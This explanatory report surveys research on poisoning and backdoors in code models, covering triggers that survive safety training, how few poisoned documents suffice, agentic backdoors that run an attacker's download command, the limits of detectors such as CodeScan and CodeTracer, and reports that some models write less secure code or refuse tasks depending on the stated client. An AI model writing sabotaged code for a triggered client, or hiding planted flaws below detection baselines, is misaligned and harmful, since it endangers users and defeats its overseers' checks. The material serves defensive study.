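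In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger. Prompts that only resembled it became less likely to set off the bad behaviour, but the real trigger still worked, so a tester could have wrongly concluded that the training had removed the bad behaviour.

Backdoors probably persist through safety training because training mainly changes a model's behavior on inputs like those in the training data. If the trigger never appears in that data, a backdoored model already answers all the examples well, so the training does little to change how it responds to the trigger.

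Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, after pretraining and with full control of the models. Their result doesn't show that models develop backdoors by accident, or how many published models contain one. It also doesn't show whether a backdoor that came from a few web pages in the pretraining data would survive everything a company does to its model afterwards.

### How many poisoned documents does it take?

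Researchers long described poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker always needed to poison 0.1% of it, larger models would be safer, because 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

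They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In the main experiment, each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models saw more clean text. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, and their share of the data was

420,000 / (20 × number of parameters)

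| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on models of every size, although the documents' share of the training data was about a twentieth as large for the largest model as for the smallest. With 100 documents, it didn't work on any of them. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 indicates noticeably worse text, and in the successful attacks the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

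Researchers found the same pattern with two other behaviours. They continued training an existing model to make it switch from English to German, and they used fine-tuning to make a model answer harmful requests. In the fine-tuning experiment, the number of poisoned examples still mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

### Does the result apply to insecure code?

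None of these behaviours involved writing vulnerable code, so 250 isn't an estimate of how many documents would make a coding assistant insecure. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for backdoors in code, which earlier work found harder to plant than ones that produce gibberish.

The trigger matters too. Take a corpus with 10,000 examples of code that chooses an encryption mode, 20% of which use ECB. An attacker adds 250 more examples with ECB. A model that matches the frequencies in its data perfectly would then choose ECB with probability

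(2,000 + 250) / (10,000 + 250) ≈ 22%

In a corpus ten times as large, the same 250 examples would raise the probability only from 20% to 20.2%. But if the attacker's examples all contain a trigger that appears nowhere else, every example with that trigger uses ECB, however much clean data the corpus contains.

This explanation is simplified: it doesn't show why 100 documents failed, and it ignores that a real model also draws on similar code without the trigger. Still, it gives a reason to expect a small, fixed number of documents to work better for a backdoor than for poisoning without a trigger. Schuster and colleagues' attacks on every user and Cotroneo and colleagues' attacks used no trigger, and in both experiments the poisoned examples probably made up a large part of the relevant data.

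Anthropic points out that attackers would find it harder to get poisoned documents into a company's training data than to write more of them. The backdoor must then survive later training and any checks by the company. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened. They didn't test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, and they called earlier evidence on this point, including *Sleeper Agents*, inconclusive.

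### From poisoned web text to an agent's actions

A year later, researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and poisoned only the pretraining data. They then used fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning, all with clean data, to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by running commands. The poisoned data was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and starts a program from the attacker's server.

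The experiment compared two kinds of trigger: a rare piece of text that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, and an ordinary piece of text that occurs naturally on a particular organisation's computers. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts at the same prompt contained the malicious command, when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned and all the clean training was finished.

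| Model size (parameters) | Rare trigger | Ordinary trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Clean models never produced it. The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on tests of general ability and command writing, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

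The clean training failed to remove the backdoor and made it work more often. Success rates were low right after pretraining, when the models couldn't yet follow the format of a conversation with an agent, and rose once clean fine-tuning had taught them that format. The later stages changed little. A company that tested for the backdoor only after pretraining could therefore have missed it.

At 0.1%, the attack used about 500,000 documents, compared with 250 in the study that trained models to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare trigger and the largest model. In a single run with 2,500 documents, the backdoor survived only weakly: the agent produced the command for 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts, compared with 20% in a matching run at the full amount. This suggests that more poison is needed for an action to survive an agent's full training than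 for a model to produce gibberish straight after pretraining, although the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

Larger models were easier to poison, and Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. However, their largest model is tiny by current standards, and they didn't include the mid-training on selected data that many companies now use. They also used the same malicious command every time. To plant vulnerabilities, a model would have to adapt them to each program, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would be as persistent.

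Attackers can also target the stages after pretraining. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), who work on security at Microsoft, discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

### Known incidents

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone poisoning a deployed code model to make it write vulnerabilities. In the experiments on planting insecure code, researchers trained or fine-tuned the models themselves. Most of these models were small and openly available, and none was a commercial coding assistant poisoned by an outsider through its regular training data.

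The closest reported incident involved a model's safety restrictions rather than vulnerable code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get around R1's restrictions. If this account is right, one person without special access influenced a widely used model through public code. But Banerjee and Aarne rely on a description that Pliny co-wrote, and outsiders can't easily check what was in DeepSeek's training data.

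Attackers have tampered with the software around code models. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a doctored copy of the Claude Code extension that was available for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026 in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. An Anthropic employee confirmed that the copies on the company's own channels were unaffected. The attackers had changed the extension, not the Claude model it uses. The article also describes a file written to persuade Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to install a malicious package, which was an attempt at prompt injection rather than poisoning.

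These methods may be easier than poisoning. A doctored extension works as soon as someone installs it. An attacker who poisons public code has to wait for a company to collect it, train on it and release the model, without knowing whether the poison will survive. This could explain why the known attacks on coding assistants differ so much from the experiments.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. Someone who discovers a vulnerability in AI-written code would normally fix it and assume it was an ordinary mistake, since untampered models make so many. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack that exploits this by keeping the number of planted flaws within the normal range for AI-written code. In their scenario, the company takes nine months to discover that its model has been compromised.

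## How does a planted weakness differ from an accidental one, and can tests tell?

A company that suspects someone has poisoned its code model can examine the model's answers and, if the company kept it, the training data. The signs to look for depend on how planted weaknesses differ from accidental ones.

| | Accidental weakness | Planted weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Nobody wanted it | Someone chose it |
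| Who knows of it | Perhaps nobody, until someone tests the model | The attacker, from the start |
| How specific it is | Usually many kinds of flaw | Usually one flaw or a few |
| Whether it depends on a cue | Often on the task and the surrounding code | On the trigger, if it is a backdoor |
| Whether an attacker can count on it | Partly, after studying the model | More, but not completely |

Only intent separates the two completely, and a model's output doesn't reveal it. The other differences have exceptions.

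An attacker who plants a flaw knows about it first but may not be the only one who can use it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors in models that sort inputs into classes. These backdoors work only for someone with a secret key, whereas anyone can potentially exploit a model's natural weak points. In a code model, however, the secret trigger only controls when the model writes the flaw. Once the clinic's program uses ECB, anyone who steals the file can exploit that weakness.

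Dependence on a cue is also weak evidence that a weakness was planted. Sun and colleagues found that an untampered agent left out a length check when similar code nearby lacked one. Image models trained on clean data can respond to accidental cues that work like planted triggers, according to *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022).

### Can an attacker count on accidental flaws?

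Accidental flaws can be useful to an attacker because they follow patterns. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, write web applications. They scanned the code and made a table of which flaws tended to accompany which visible features, such as a login form or a file upload. They then used the table to predict flaws in new applications by the same model from the features alone.

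At least one prediction matched a finding of the scanner CodeQL in 69% of the new applications, compared with 10% for the same number of random guesses. With the scanner Semgrep, the figures were 73% and 20%. The habits carried over between kinds of application. When the researchers left a category, such as online shops, out of the table and tested on it, the success rate for GPT-5.2 with CodeQL fell only from 84% to 81%. Using another model's table lowered the share of correctly predicted Semgrep findings by an average of 16 percentage points, so some of the habits are specific to particular models.

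A single correct prediction counts as a success, and each application received about five predictions for CodeQL or eight for Semgrep. The table's predictions were most precise for Gemini 3 Pro, but even then only 54% were right. The findings came from scanners rather than exploit tests, and a manual check found that 82% of the CodeQL findings and 74% of the Semgrep findings were genuine insecure patterns. An attacker would still need to know which model wrote the application and test whether a predicted flaw was exploitable.

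Planted flaws aren't certain to appear either. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on poisoned data, using eight published attacks and three kinds of flaw. The models produced the planted flaw for 17% to 89% of the targeted prompts, depending on the attack and the flaw. The main advantage of planting a flaw is therefore that the poisoner can choose one that suits a particular plan and, with a backdoor, the situations in which it appears. Someone who studies an untampered model can use only the flaws it already tends to produce.

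### What the two lines of research take from each other

Researchers who study poisoning use studies of accidental flaws to justify their assumptions. Aghakhani and colleagues assume that a developer will accept a poisoned model's suggestions with little checking, citing the experiment by Perry and colleagues. That experiment measured accidental flaws, not how closely people read the suggestions, and its overall result narrowly missed statistical significance. The later laboratory study by Oh and colleagues supports the assumption better, because developers in it accepted most of the flaws that a poisoned code-generation tool suggested.

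Cotroneo and colleagues also reused existing test material, building their dataset from two collections meant for measuring the security of AI-written code. One of these includes 83 Python samples from Pearce and colleagues' study of Copilot. Cotroneo and colleagues wrote a secure version of every flawed sample, which explains why their models started from a rate of 0% vulnerable code. By comparison, about 38% of Copilot's Python programs were vulnerable in the study by Pearce and colleagues.

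Studies of accidental flaws borrow less from studies of planted ones than the other way around, although Kordonsky and colleagues do take the attacker's point of view, treating the habits of a model no one has tampered with as something to exploit.

Poisoning is easier to detect in a model that wrote no vulnerable code before the attack, because every vulnerable answer afterwards is evidence of poisoning. In a model that already writes vulnerable code, poisoning without a trigger only makes such code more common.

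### How a high baseline hides a planted increase

Suppose an investigator has a suspected model and a clean version of the same model, and wants to know whether the suspected one writes vulnerable code more often. A standard formula gives the number of answers needed from each:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

- n is the number of answers from each model.
- p₁ is the share of the clean model's answers that are vulnerable, and p₂ is the share for the suspected model.
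- z_α/2 sets the risk of a false alarm. At a significance level of 5%, it is 1.96, and two identical models will appear to differ in 5% of tests.
- z_β sets the chance of detecting a real difference. For a chance of 80%, which statisticians call 80% power, it is 0.84.

The terms p(1 − p) measure how much the results vary by chance. They are small when a flaw is very rare or very common, and largest when it appears in half the answers. For a rise from 2% to 10%, the formula gives

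n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0196 + 0.09) / 0.08² ≈ 135

and for a rise from 40% to 48%,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.2496) / 0.08² ≈ 600

Both rises are eight percentage points, but the second takes more than four times as many answers to detect. The next table adds two smaller rises. Its last column shows the share of the suspected model's vulnerable answers that are due to the attack, (p₂ − p₁) / p₂.

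| Clean model | Suspected model | Answers needed from each | Vulnerable answers due to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 135 | 80% |
| 40% | 48% | 600 | 17% |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 9,500 | 5% |

When the baseline rate of vulnerable answers is high, an investigator needs more answers to detect the attack, and each vulnerable answer is weaker evidence of it. If the attack raises the rate from 40% to 48%, five of every six vulnerable answers would have been vulnerable without it.

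Generating and scanning 600 answers takes little effort, but checking them by hand takes a lot. The calculation holds only if every answer is independent and the investigator tests for only one weakness. A model tends to repeat itself on the same prompt, so 600 answers to 30 prompts provide less information than one answer to each of 600 prompts. An investigator who tests for 20 independent weaknesses at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Correcting for this with a stricter level nearly doubles the number of answers needed.

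Backdoors are harder to find this way. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 100 test prompts and always produces the flaw. The overall flaw rate then rises only from 40% to 40.6%, and the investigator needs more than 100,000 answers from each model to detect the difference. If the trigger never appears in the prompts, collecting more answers won't reveal the backdoor.

The bigger obstacle is getting a clean version of the model to compare against. A company may have an earlier version, but two versions can differ for ordinary reasons. For example, flaws in code that loads YAML data became about twice as common between the two Copilot studies, and nobody has shown that tampering caused this. The test would easily have detected that rise, but it couldn't have identified the cause.

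### Looking for poison in the training data

A company that kept its training data can search it directly for poisoned examples. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested three ways of doing this on a larger version of Cotroneo and colleagues' dataset, with poisoned examples that contained no trigger.

The most successful method was simply to scan the examples with Semgrep. With 60 poisoned examples among about 1,200, Semgrep flagged 35 of them, missed 25, and also flagged 80 clean ones. Researchers often combine such results into an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It uses precision, the share of flagged items that really are poisoned, and recall, the share of poisoned items the method finds:

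precision = 35 / 115 ≈ 0.30

recall = 35 / 60 ≈ 0.58

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.40

The two other methods look for examples that stand out in a trained model's internal activity. Even when a fifth of the data was poisoned, neither scored above 0.40, while Semgrep reached 0.70. On clean data, one version of the method that reached 0.40 wrongly flagged about 61% of the examples. The models were small and the dataset tiny by commercial standards, so these scores are weak evidence of the exact rates in a large corpus.

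All of the clean examples in the experiment were meant to be secure, so a vulnerable example was always a poisoned one. But in public code, programmers have written many of the same flaws by accident. A perfect scanner would find every file that uses ECB for confidential data, but it couldn't identify which ones an attacker had written.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring pattern. They showed that an attacker can use an object as ordinary as a hat to trigger a backdoor in an image classifier. They added hats to some of the cat pictures in the training data, keeping the correct labels. Adding a hat to another picture then pushed the model towards "cat".

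Detection methods therefore need an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the data. Let g(k) be how well the model does, on average, on examples with a certain pattern when its training data contains k other examples with that pattern. The pattern's strength is the gain from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A trigger has high strength if the model can learn it from a few examples. The method worked against several standard attacks on image models. In code, however, a model may also learn a great deal from a few examples of a new library, and poisoning without a trigger can add examples to an existing pattern instead of creating a new one.

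### How CodeScan searches a model for planted flaws

CodeScan, the scanner that Yan and colleagues developed, needs neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. It relies on a different assumption, that a clean model would answer certain prompts securely. It works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a weakness and collects 20 ordinary pieces of code that stop just before a security-sensitive step. A secure continuation must be the expected one.
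2. The software adds the same token to the end of all 20 prompts and lets the model continue each one. It repeats this for each token in a large vocabulary until it finds a planted flaw or runs out of tokens.
3. It groups the 20 answers by structure, line by line, ignoring differences in details such as variable names. If most answers share a structure, it keeps the shared lines as a suspect.
4. A language model, GPT-5-mini in the main tests, checks whether the suspect lines contain the chosen weakness. If they do, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned.

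CodeScan can find a backdoor without knowing its trigger by adding tokens to the start of the model's answer. A backdoored model rarely starts writing the planted code when the trigger is absent. But if the answer already begins with the first token of that code, the model is likely to write the rest.

Grouping by structure is necessary because a poisoned model may write the same flaw with different file and variable names. A group counts as dominant if it has more than five answers and is at least twice as large as the next. If 20 answers form groups of 12, 4, 2 and 2, the group of 12 is dominant. Otherwise the software calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread:

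H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Four groups of five answers each give an entropy of H = 2, the highest possible value for four groups, and the software treats the answers as having nothing in common at that point. If the entropy is below 85% of the maximum, the software follows the two largest groups further.

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models they had fine-tuned themselves. Of the 111 models with about 7 billion parameters, 84 were poisoned and 27 were clean. The other six were larger, and all were poisoned. The tests covered three weaknesses: unsafe display of web pages, disabled certificate checks, and network services open to more networks than necessary.

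CodeScan flagged all 84 of the smaller poisoned models and recovered the planted code correctly in 81. This gives an average F1 score of about 0.98, but that score includes only poisoned models. It measures whether the scanner found the right code in them, not whether it could tell them from clean ones. Yan and colleagues report the false alarms separately:

| Method | Clean models wrongly flagged | Average scanning time |
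|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 2 of 27 (7.4%) | 58 minutes |
| Vulnerability check without grouping | 3 of 27 (11.1%) | 176 minutes |
| BAIT, an earlier scanner for language models in general | 19 of 27 (70.4%) | 272 minutes |

The vulnerability check alone flagged every poisoned model and caused only one more false alarm than CodeScan, though it was helped by the researchers testing it on the correct first token when it ran out of time. Still, grouping seems to make the scan much faster and less compute-intensive, but not much more accurate. The vulnerability check, which looks for insecure code and not for tampering, accounts for most of the scan's ability to separate poisoned models from clean ones.

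With two false alarms among 27 models, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. Even at the observed 7.4%, most alarms would be false if poisoning is rare. Suppose one of every 1,000 models is poisoned and CodeScan always detects it. It would also flag about 74 of the 999 clean models, so only one alarm in 75 would be correct. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but the lack of confirmed cases gives no reason to expect a much higher rate.

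CodeScan still worked fairly well when the attack changed. Yan and colleagues varied the amount of poison and found no level at which the attack worked reliably but escaped detection. When they planted three different forms of one flaw in the same model, CodeScan missed one, although the attack also became less reliable. They didn't test commercial assistants, coding agents, or models poisoned during pretraining.

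### Would CodeScan flag an innocent bad habit?

CodeScan's central assumption fails if an untampered model consistently writes the same insecure code. This happened in Yan and colleagues' own tests, where untampered models often wrote network code that accepts connections from every network the computer is attached to. Tutorials commonly do this, but it can expose a service to outsiders, and it was one of the three weaknesses CodeScan was meant to detect. To prevent false alarms, the researchers set the vulnerability checker to ignore the most common form of the pattern.

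They could do this safely because they knew which code they had planted, and it took a different form. An investigator wouldn't know what had been planted. The exception may keep the scanner from wrongly flagging clean models, but it also keeps the scanner from detecting an attacker who has made the same habit more common.

A clean model's insecure habit can cause a false alarm even when most of its answers are secure. For example, the model might write one insecure structure for 8 of 20 prompts, and three different secure structures for four prompts each. The insecure group counts as dominant because it has more than five answers and is twice as large as any other. If the checker then recognises the flaw, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned.

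Real models have habits at least this strong. Pearce and colleagues found the targeted flaw in 15 of the 23 programs that Copilot wrote for their `ping` scenario. Kordonsky and colleagues measured how regularly a feature came with the same flaws, and for account registration the measure reached 100% in four of the six models. CodeScan would probably flag some of these models if a tester prompted them with similar tasks.

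Yan and colleagues cite the Copilot study by Pearce and colleagues as a precedent for testing one known weakness at a time. But that study also shows why it is risky to assume that a clean model would complete a prompt with the expected secure code. That code may be secure because the programmer who wrote the original file was careful, and a clean model might not write the same thing. The tester still needs a clean model to find out.

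Where the prompt stops also matters. If the clinic's code stopped just before the name of the encryption mode, adding the token `ECB` would make every answer insecure, even from a clean model. Yan and colleagues avoid this by cutting the code before the entire security-sensitive step, but an added token can still lead a clean model to write a common insecure pattern that it would otherwise have avoided.

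So CodeScan could well flag an untampered model that consistently writes the same flaw. It can show that a model keeps writing a certain flaw, which is useful to know before anyone relies on the model, but not that someone planted the flaw.

### Tracing a bad answer to its training data

Another approach starts with a single insecure answer and looks for the training examples behind it. Gao and colleagues' CodeTracer does this using the fine-tuning data, so it is meant for the company that fine-tuned the model. A user reports a prompt and the insecure code the model wrote in response. An outside language model then describes the flaw in a structured form that doesn't depend on variable names or other surface details.

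Comparing this description with every file would take too long, so the software narrows the search. A code encoder, which is a model that turns code into a list of numbers, places similar pieces of code close together. CodeTracer splits each training file d into pieces dᵢ and compares them with the insecure code c:

score(d) = maxᵢ similarity(c, dᵢ)

Using the maximum means that one suspicious function is enough to give a file a high score, even if the file is long and otherwise harmless. The software keeps the 500 files with the highest scores. The language model checks each one for the same unsafe behaviour as the reported code. If it finds that behaviour, CodeTracer labels the file as poisoned.

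In most of the tests, Gao and colleagues hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while the ten other methods they compared usually missed more than half. Tracing one answer took less than a minute and cost about $0.33.

The false alarm rate looks negligible because the clean collection is so large. In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a rate the researchers round to 0.00. It also flagged nearly all of the 20 poisoned files, so about two thirds of the files it flagged were clean. Across the tests, it flagged between 25 and 72 clean files. Some of these may have contained the same flaw, because the clean collection was a random sample of code from GitHub.

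Removing the flagged files reduced the attacks' success rate to 3% or less, which is good evidence that those files included the cause of the planted behaviour. But a similar drop wouldn't prove that someone had planted a weakness. If a model writes ECB because of old tutorials, removing every file with ECB from its training data should also make ECB less common.

Gao and colleagues assume that a backdoor caused the reported answer and don't consider other causes. Suppose the clinic's developer reports an ECB suggestion from a model that nobody tampered with, but whose training data includes 300 files with the same mistake. CodeTracer would look for files that share the unsafe behaviour and could label many of the 300 as poisoned, even though the people who wrote them weren't trying to influence an AI model. An attacker could also send a false report to cast suspicion on someone else's code.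 Gao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest having a person review reports first.

A company can use attribution to find which files to examine, then retrain the model without them to see whether they influenced it. Proving intent takes evidence about the people who published the files. Investigators could check whether new accounts added the files at about the same time, or whether someone copied secure code and changed only the part that made it safe. Even if many nearly identical files appear suddenly, the cause can be innocent, because programmers copy popular tutorials, including their mistakes. Messages or payments would be stronger evidence.

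## Were the context-dependent flaws in Chinese models planted?

Security companies have reported that some Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt mentions a politically sensitive group or a US government client. The mention has nothing to do with the programming task, so it works like the trigger of a backdoor. But it may instead be a natural trigger, a cue that changes a model's behaviour even though nobody planted it.

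Here suspicion falls on the company that made the model, which controls every stage of training and wouldn't need to sneak poisoned files into the data. The developers have published these models' weights but not their training data, so outside investigators have to work from the models' behaviour.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The first detailed report was CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers ran the published weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

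The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt told the model it was a code-generating assistant, and they varied a phrase about the client, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried 121 wordings, including one with no added phrase, and ran every task five times with each, which gave 30,250 answers per model.

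A second language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A human also scored 85 of the answers and agreed with the model 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable. Random scoring errors would tend to shrink a difference between two prompt wordings, but the scoring model could create a false difference if it rated code as less secure because it mentioned a political group.

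Without any added phrase, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. The rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

### Is the Tibet result more than chance?

Each wording produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers, and 27.2% is exactly 68 of 250. If the 19% also rests on 250 answers, and all the answers are independent, the usual test for a difference between two shares gives

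z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄) / n) = 0.082 / √(2 × 0.231 × 0.769 / 250) ≈ 2.18

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, p̄ is their average and n is the number of answers for each wording. A z of 2.18 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. If Tibet made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 3% of such comparisons.

But CrowdStrike could compare 120 wordings with the baseline. If none of them had any effect, chance alone would still produce, on average, about 3.6 results with a p-value of 0.03 or lower, half of them suggesting less secure code. A standard correction for 120 comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.0004, and the Tibet result's p-value is far above that.

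The 250 answers aren't fully independent, since they come from only 50 tasks. This could move the p-value in either direction. Using the same tasks with both wordings removes some of the random variation, but a few unusual tasks could account for most of the gap.

CrowdStrike may have better evidence than this one pair. Its list of phrases has 13 named organisations and 12 general descriptions of the client, counting "no description" as one. It also has nine political options, counting "none". The total of 121 fits a design in which only the general descriptions were combined with the political options:

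13 + 12 × 9 = 121

In that case, Tibet appeared in 12 wordings, which produced 3,000 answers. If the researchers pooled those answers and compared them with 3,000 answers to wordings without a political term, even a three-point rise would be statistically significant after a correction for eight political terms. CrowdStrike reports significant effects for several phrases, and says that mentioning Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), the Uyghurs or Tibet made code less secure. But it gives no p-values or pooled rates and doesn't say whether it pooled the data.

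The baseline also matters because the phrase about Tibet mentions an industrial control system, which could affect the code by itself. An earlier release of the results, described in Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, gave a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems without a political term. If that figure comes from the same data, nearly half of the rise from 19% to 27.2% occurs without any mention of Tibet. The remaining difference, 57 vulnerable answers against 68, has a p-value of about 0.26.

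The same release contained a much larger effect. When the control system was for the Islamic State, 42.1% of the code was flawed. R1 refused 61% of requests on behalf of that group, but even if only about 100 answers remained, the difference from 22.8% would have a p-value of roughly 0.0003 and would still be significant after the correction. But the Islamic State isn't a particularly Chinese concern. The result is consistent with a model writing worse code for clients it associates with wrongdoing, which a Western model might also do.

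CrowdStrike tested several Western models but published only their rates for prompts without added phrases, so readers can't check this. R1's refusals could also have skewed the comparison. If it refused some kinds of task more often than others, the programs it did write for the Islamic State or Falun Gong were a different mix from those in the baseline.

Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its worst cases. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025), he pointed out that the company gave a rate for one very specific scenario but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general.

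CrowdStrike also asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site had a sign-up form and an administration page, but it didn't check whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administration page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Similar sites for a football fan club had less serious flaws. Building a complete site is closer to real use than a short task is, but CrowdStrike doesn't say how many flaws it found in the fan club sites.

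### A replication that found no difference

Kroiz and Singh, two researchers in the AI safety training programme MATS, tried to reproduce the effect. In each of the four attempts described in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, they found no noticeable difference in code security or programming ability between ordinary prompts and prompts with CrowdStrike's political terms.

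They began with a small version of the original design, with two political terms, a control, and 20 tasks repeated five times. A language model again scored the code from 1 to 5. They then replaced the scores with a yes-or-no question for each task, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection. In a third attempt, they looked for a drop in R1's general programming ability. Finally, they ran 282 prompts from an existing security benchmark with each wording and checked the code with static analysis instead of an AI judge.

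The small version had little chance of detecting an effect. Its baseline rate of vulnerable answers was about 85%, and a political term that increased the odds by as much as in CrowdStrike's Tibet example would raise that only to about 90%. Even with a baseline of 19%, 100 answers per wording would have detected a rise to 27.2% only about 28% of the time. A reliable test would have needed around 410 answers per wording. The static analysis is more informative, but at the same baseline it still had only about a 64% chance of detecting that rise.

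The gap between the two baselines is puzzling. The cut-offs may differ, since Kroiz and Singh counted a score of 3 or higher as vulnerable and CrowdStrike does not give its cut-off. Kroiz and Singh's tasks may also have been harder, or their judge stricter. They had no background in security, and they warn that their failure to replicate the result may come from their approach or from details missing from the original report. A reader who looked through R1's answers to the ordinary prompts agreed with the judge that much of the code was insecure.

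The replication therefore makes a large effect across all kinds of programming less likely, but it doesn't refute CrowdStrike. It also shows that CrowdStrike published too little for others to repeat the test exactly.

### Booz Allen's test of five models

In May 2026, the American defence contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. The table also shows how often each model refused programming tasks for US agencies on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. The refusal rates are those listed in Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

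| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Sensitive tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

The 130% is not comparable with CrowdStrike's 43%. CrowdStrike measured the share of answers that were vulnerable, while Booz Allen used a score that it doesn't define precisely. If the score counts flaws, a longer program could score worse even if it had no more flaws per line.

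The sample is also smaller than it looks. According to the technical appendix, Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. It attributes the difference to refusals, but refusals can hardly explain all of it, because four of the five models refused at most 54% of even the most sensitive tasks. If the scored runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 wordings, there would be only seven or eight for each combination.

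Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times. The example it gives for the chart is a single task, building an internal administration console, so each change may compare at most 15 programs with 15 others. The appendix doesn't include the number of runs behind each change or any significance tests. In samples of that size, changes of 5% or 20% could easily be chance. Qwen3-Coder's 130% is harder to attribute to chance, but nobody outside the company can calculate how likely a change that large would be by chance alone.

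It is also not entirely clear which prompts produced these numbers. One set added only a short phrase, such as "for a United States federal agency", while another gave the model a full persona. The neutral persona was a senior software engineer. The American one worked for a defence contractor on classified systems, had to meet named security standards and took pride in "hardened, production-grade code". Comparing these two personas would change the nationality, the type of employer and the security instructions all at once. The chart's label suggests that the numbers came from the short phrase, but elsewhere the appendix says that the personas replaced that phrase in the code-writing experiments.

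Even the short phrase changes two things at once, making the client both American and a government agency. Booz Allen also tested a Chinese government agency but did not publish the change in vulnerability scores for it. If Qwen3-Coder wrote equally poor code for the Chinese agency, the trigger would be government work in general.

Booz Allen tested four Chinese models but only one American model, Claude, which is a weak control, so the results can show that models differ but not that country of origin is the reason. One of the Chinese models, Kimi K2.5, had no increase and the lowest vulnerability score of all five. If Booz Allen had tested only Kimi and Claude, it would have had no reason to suspect Chinese models of writing worse code for the US government.

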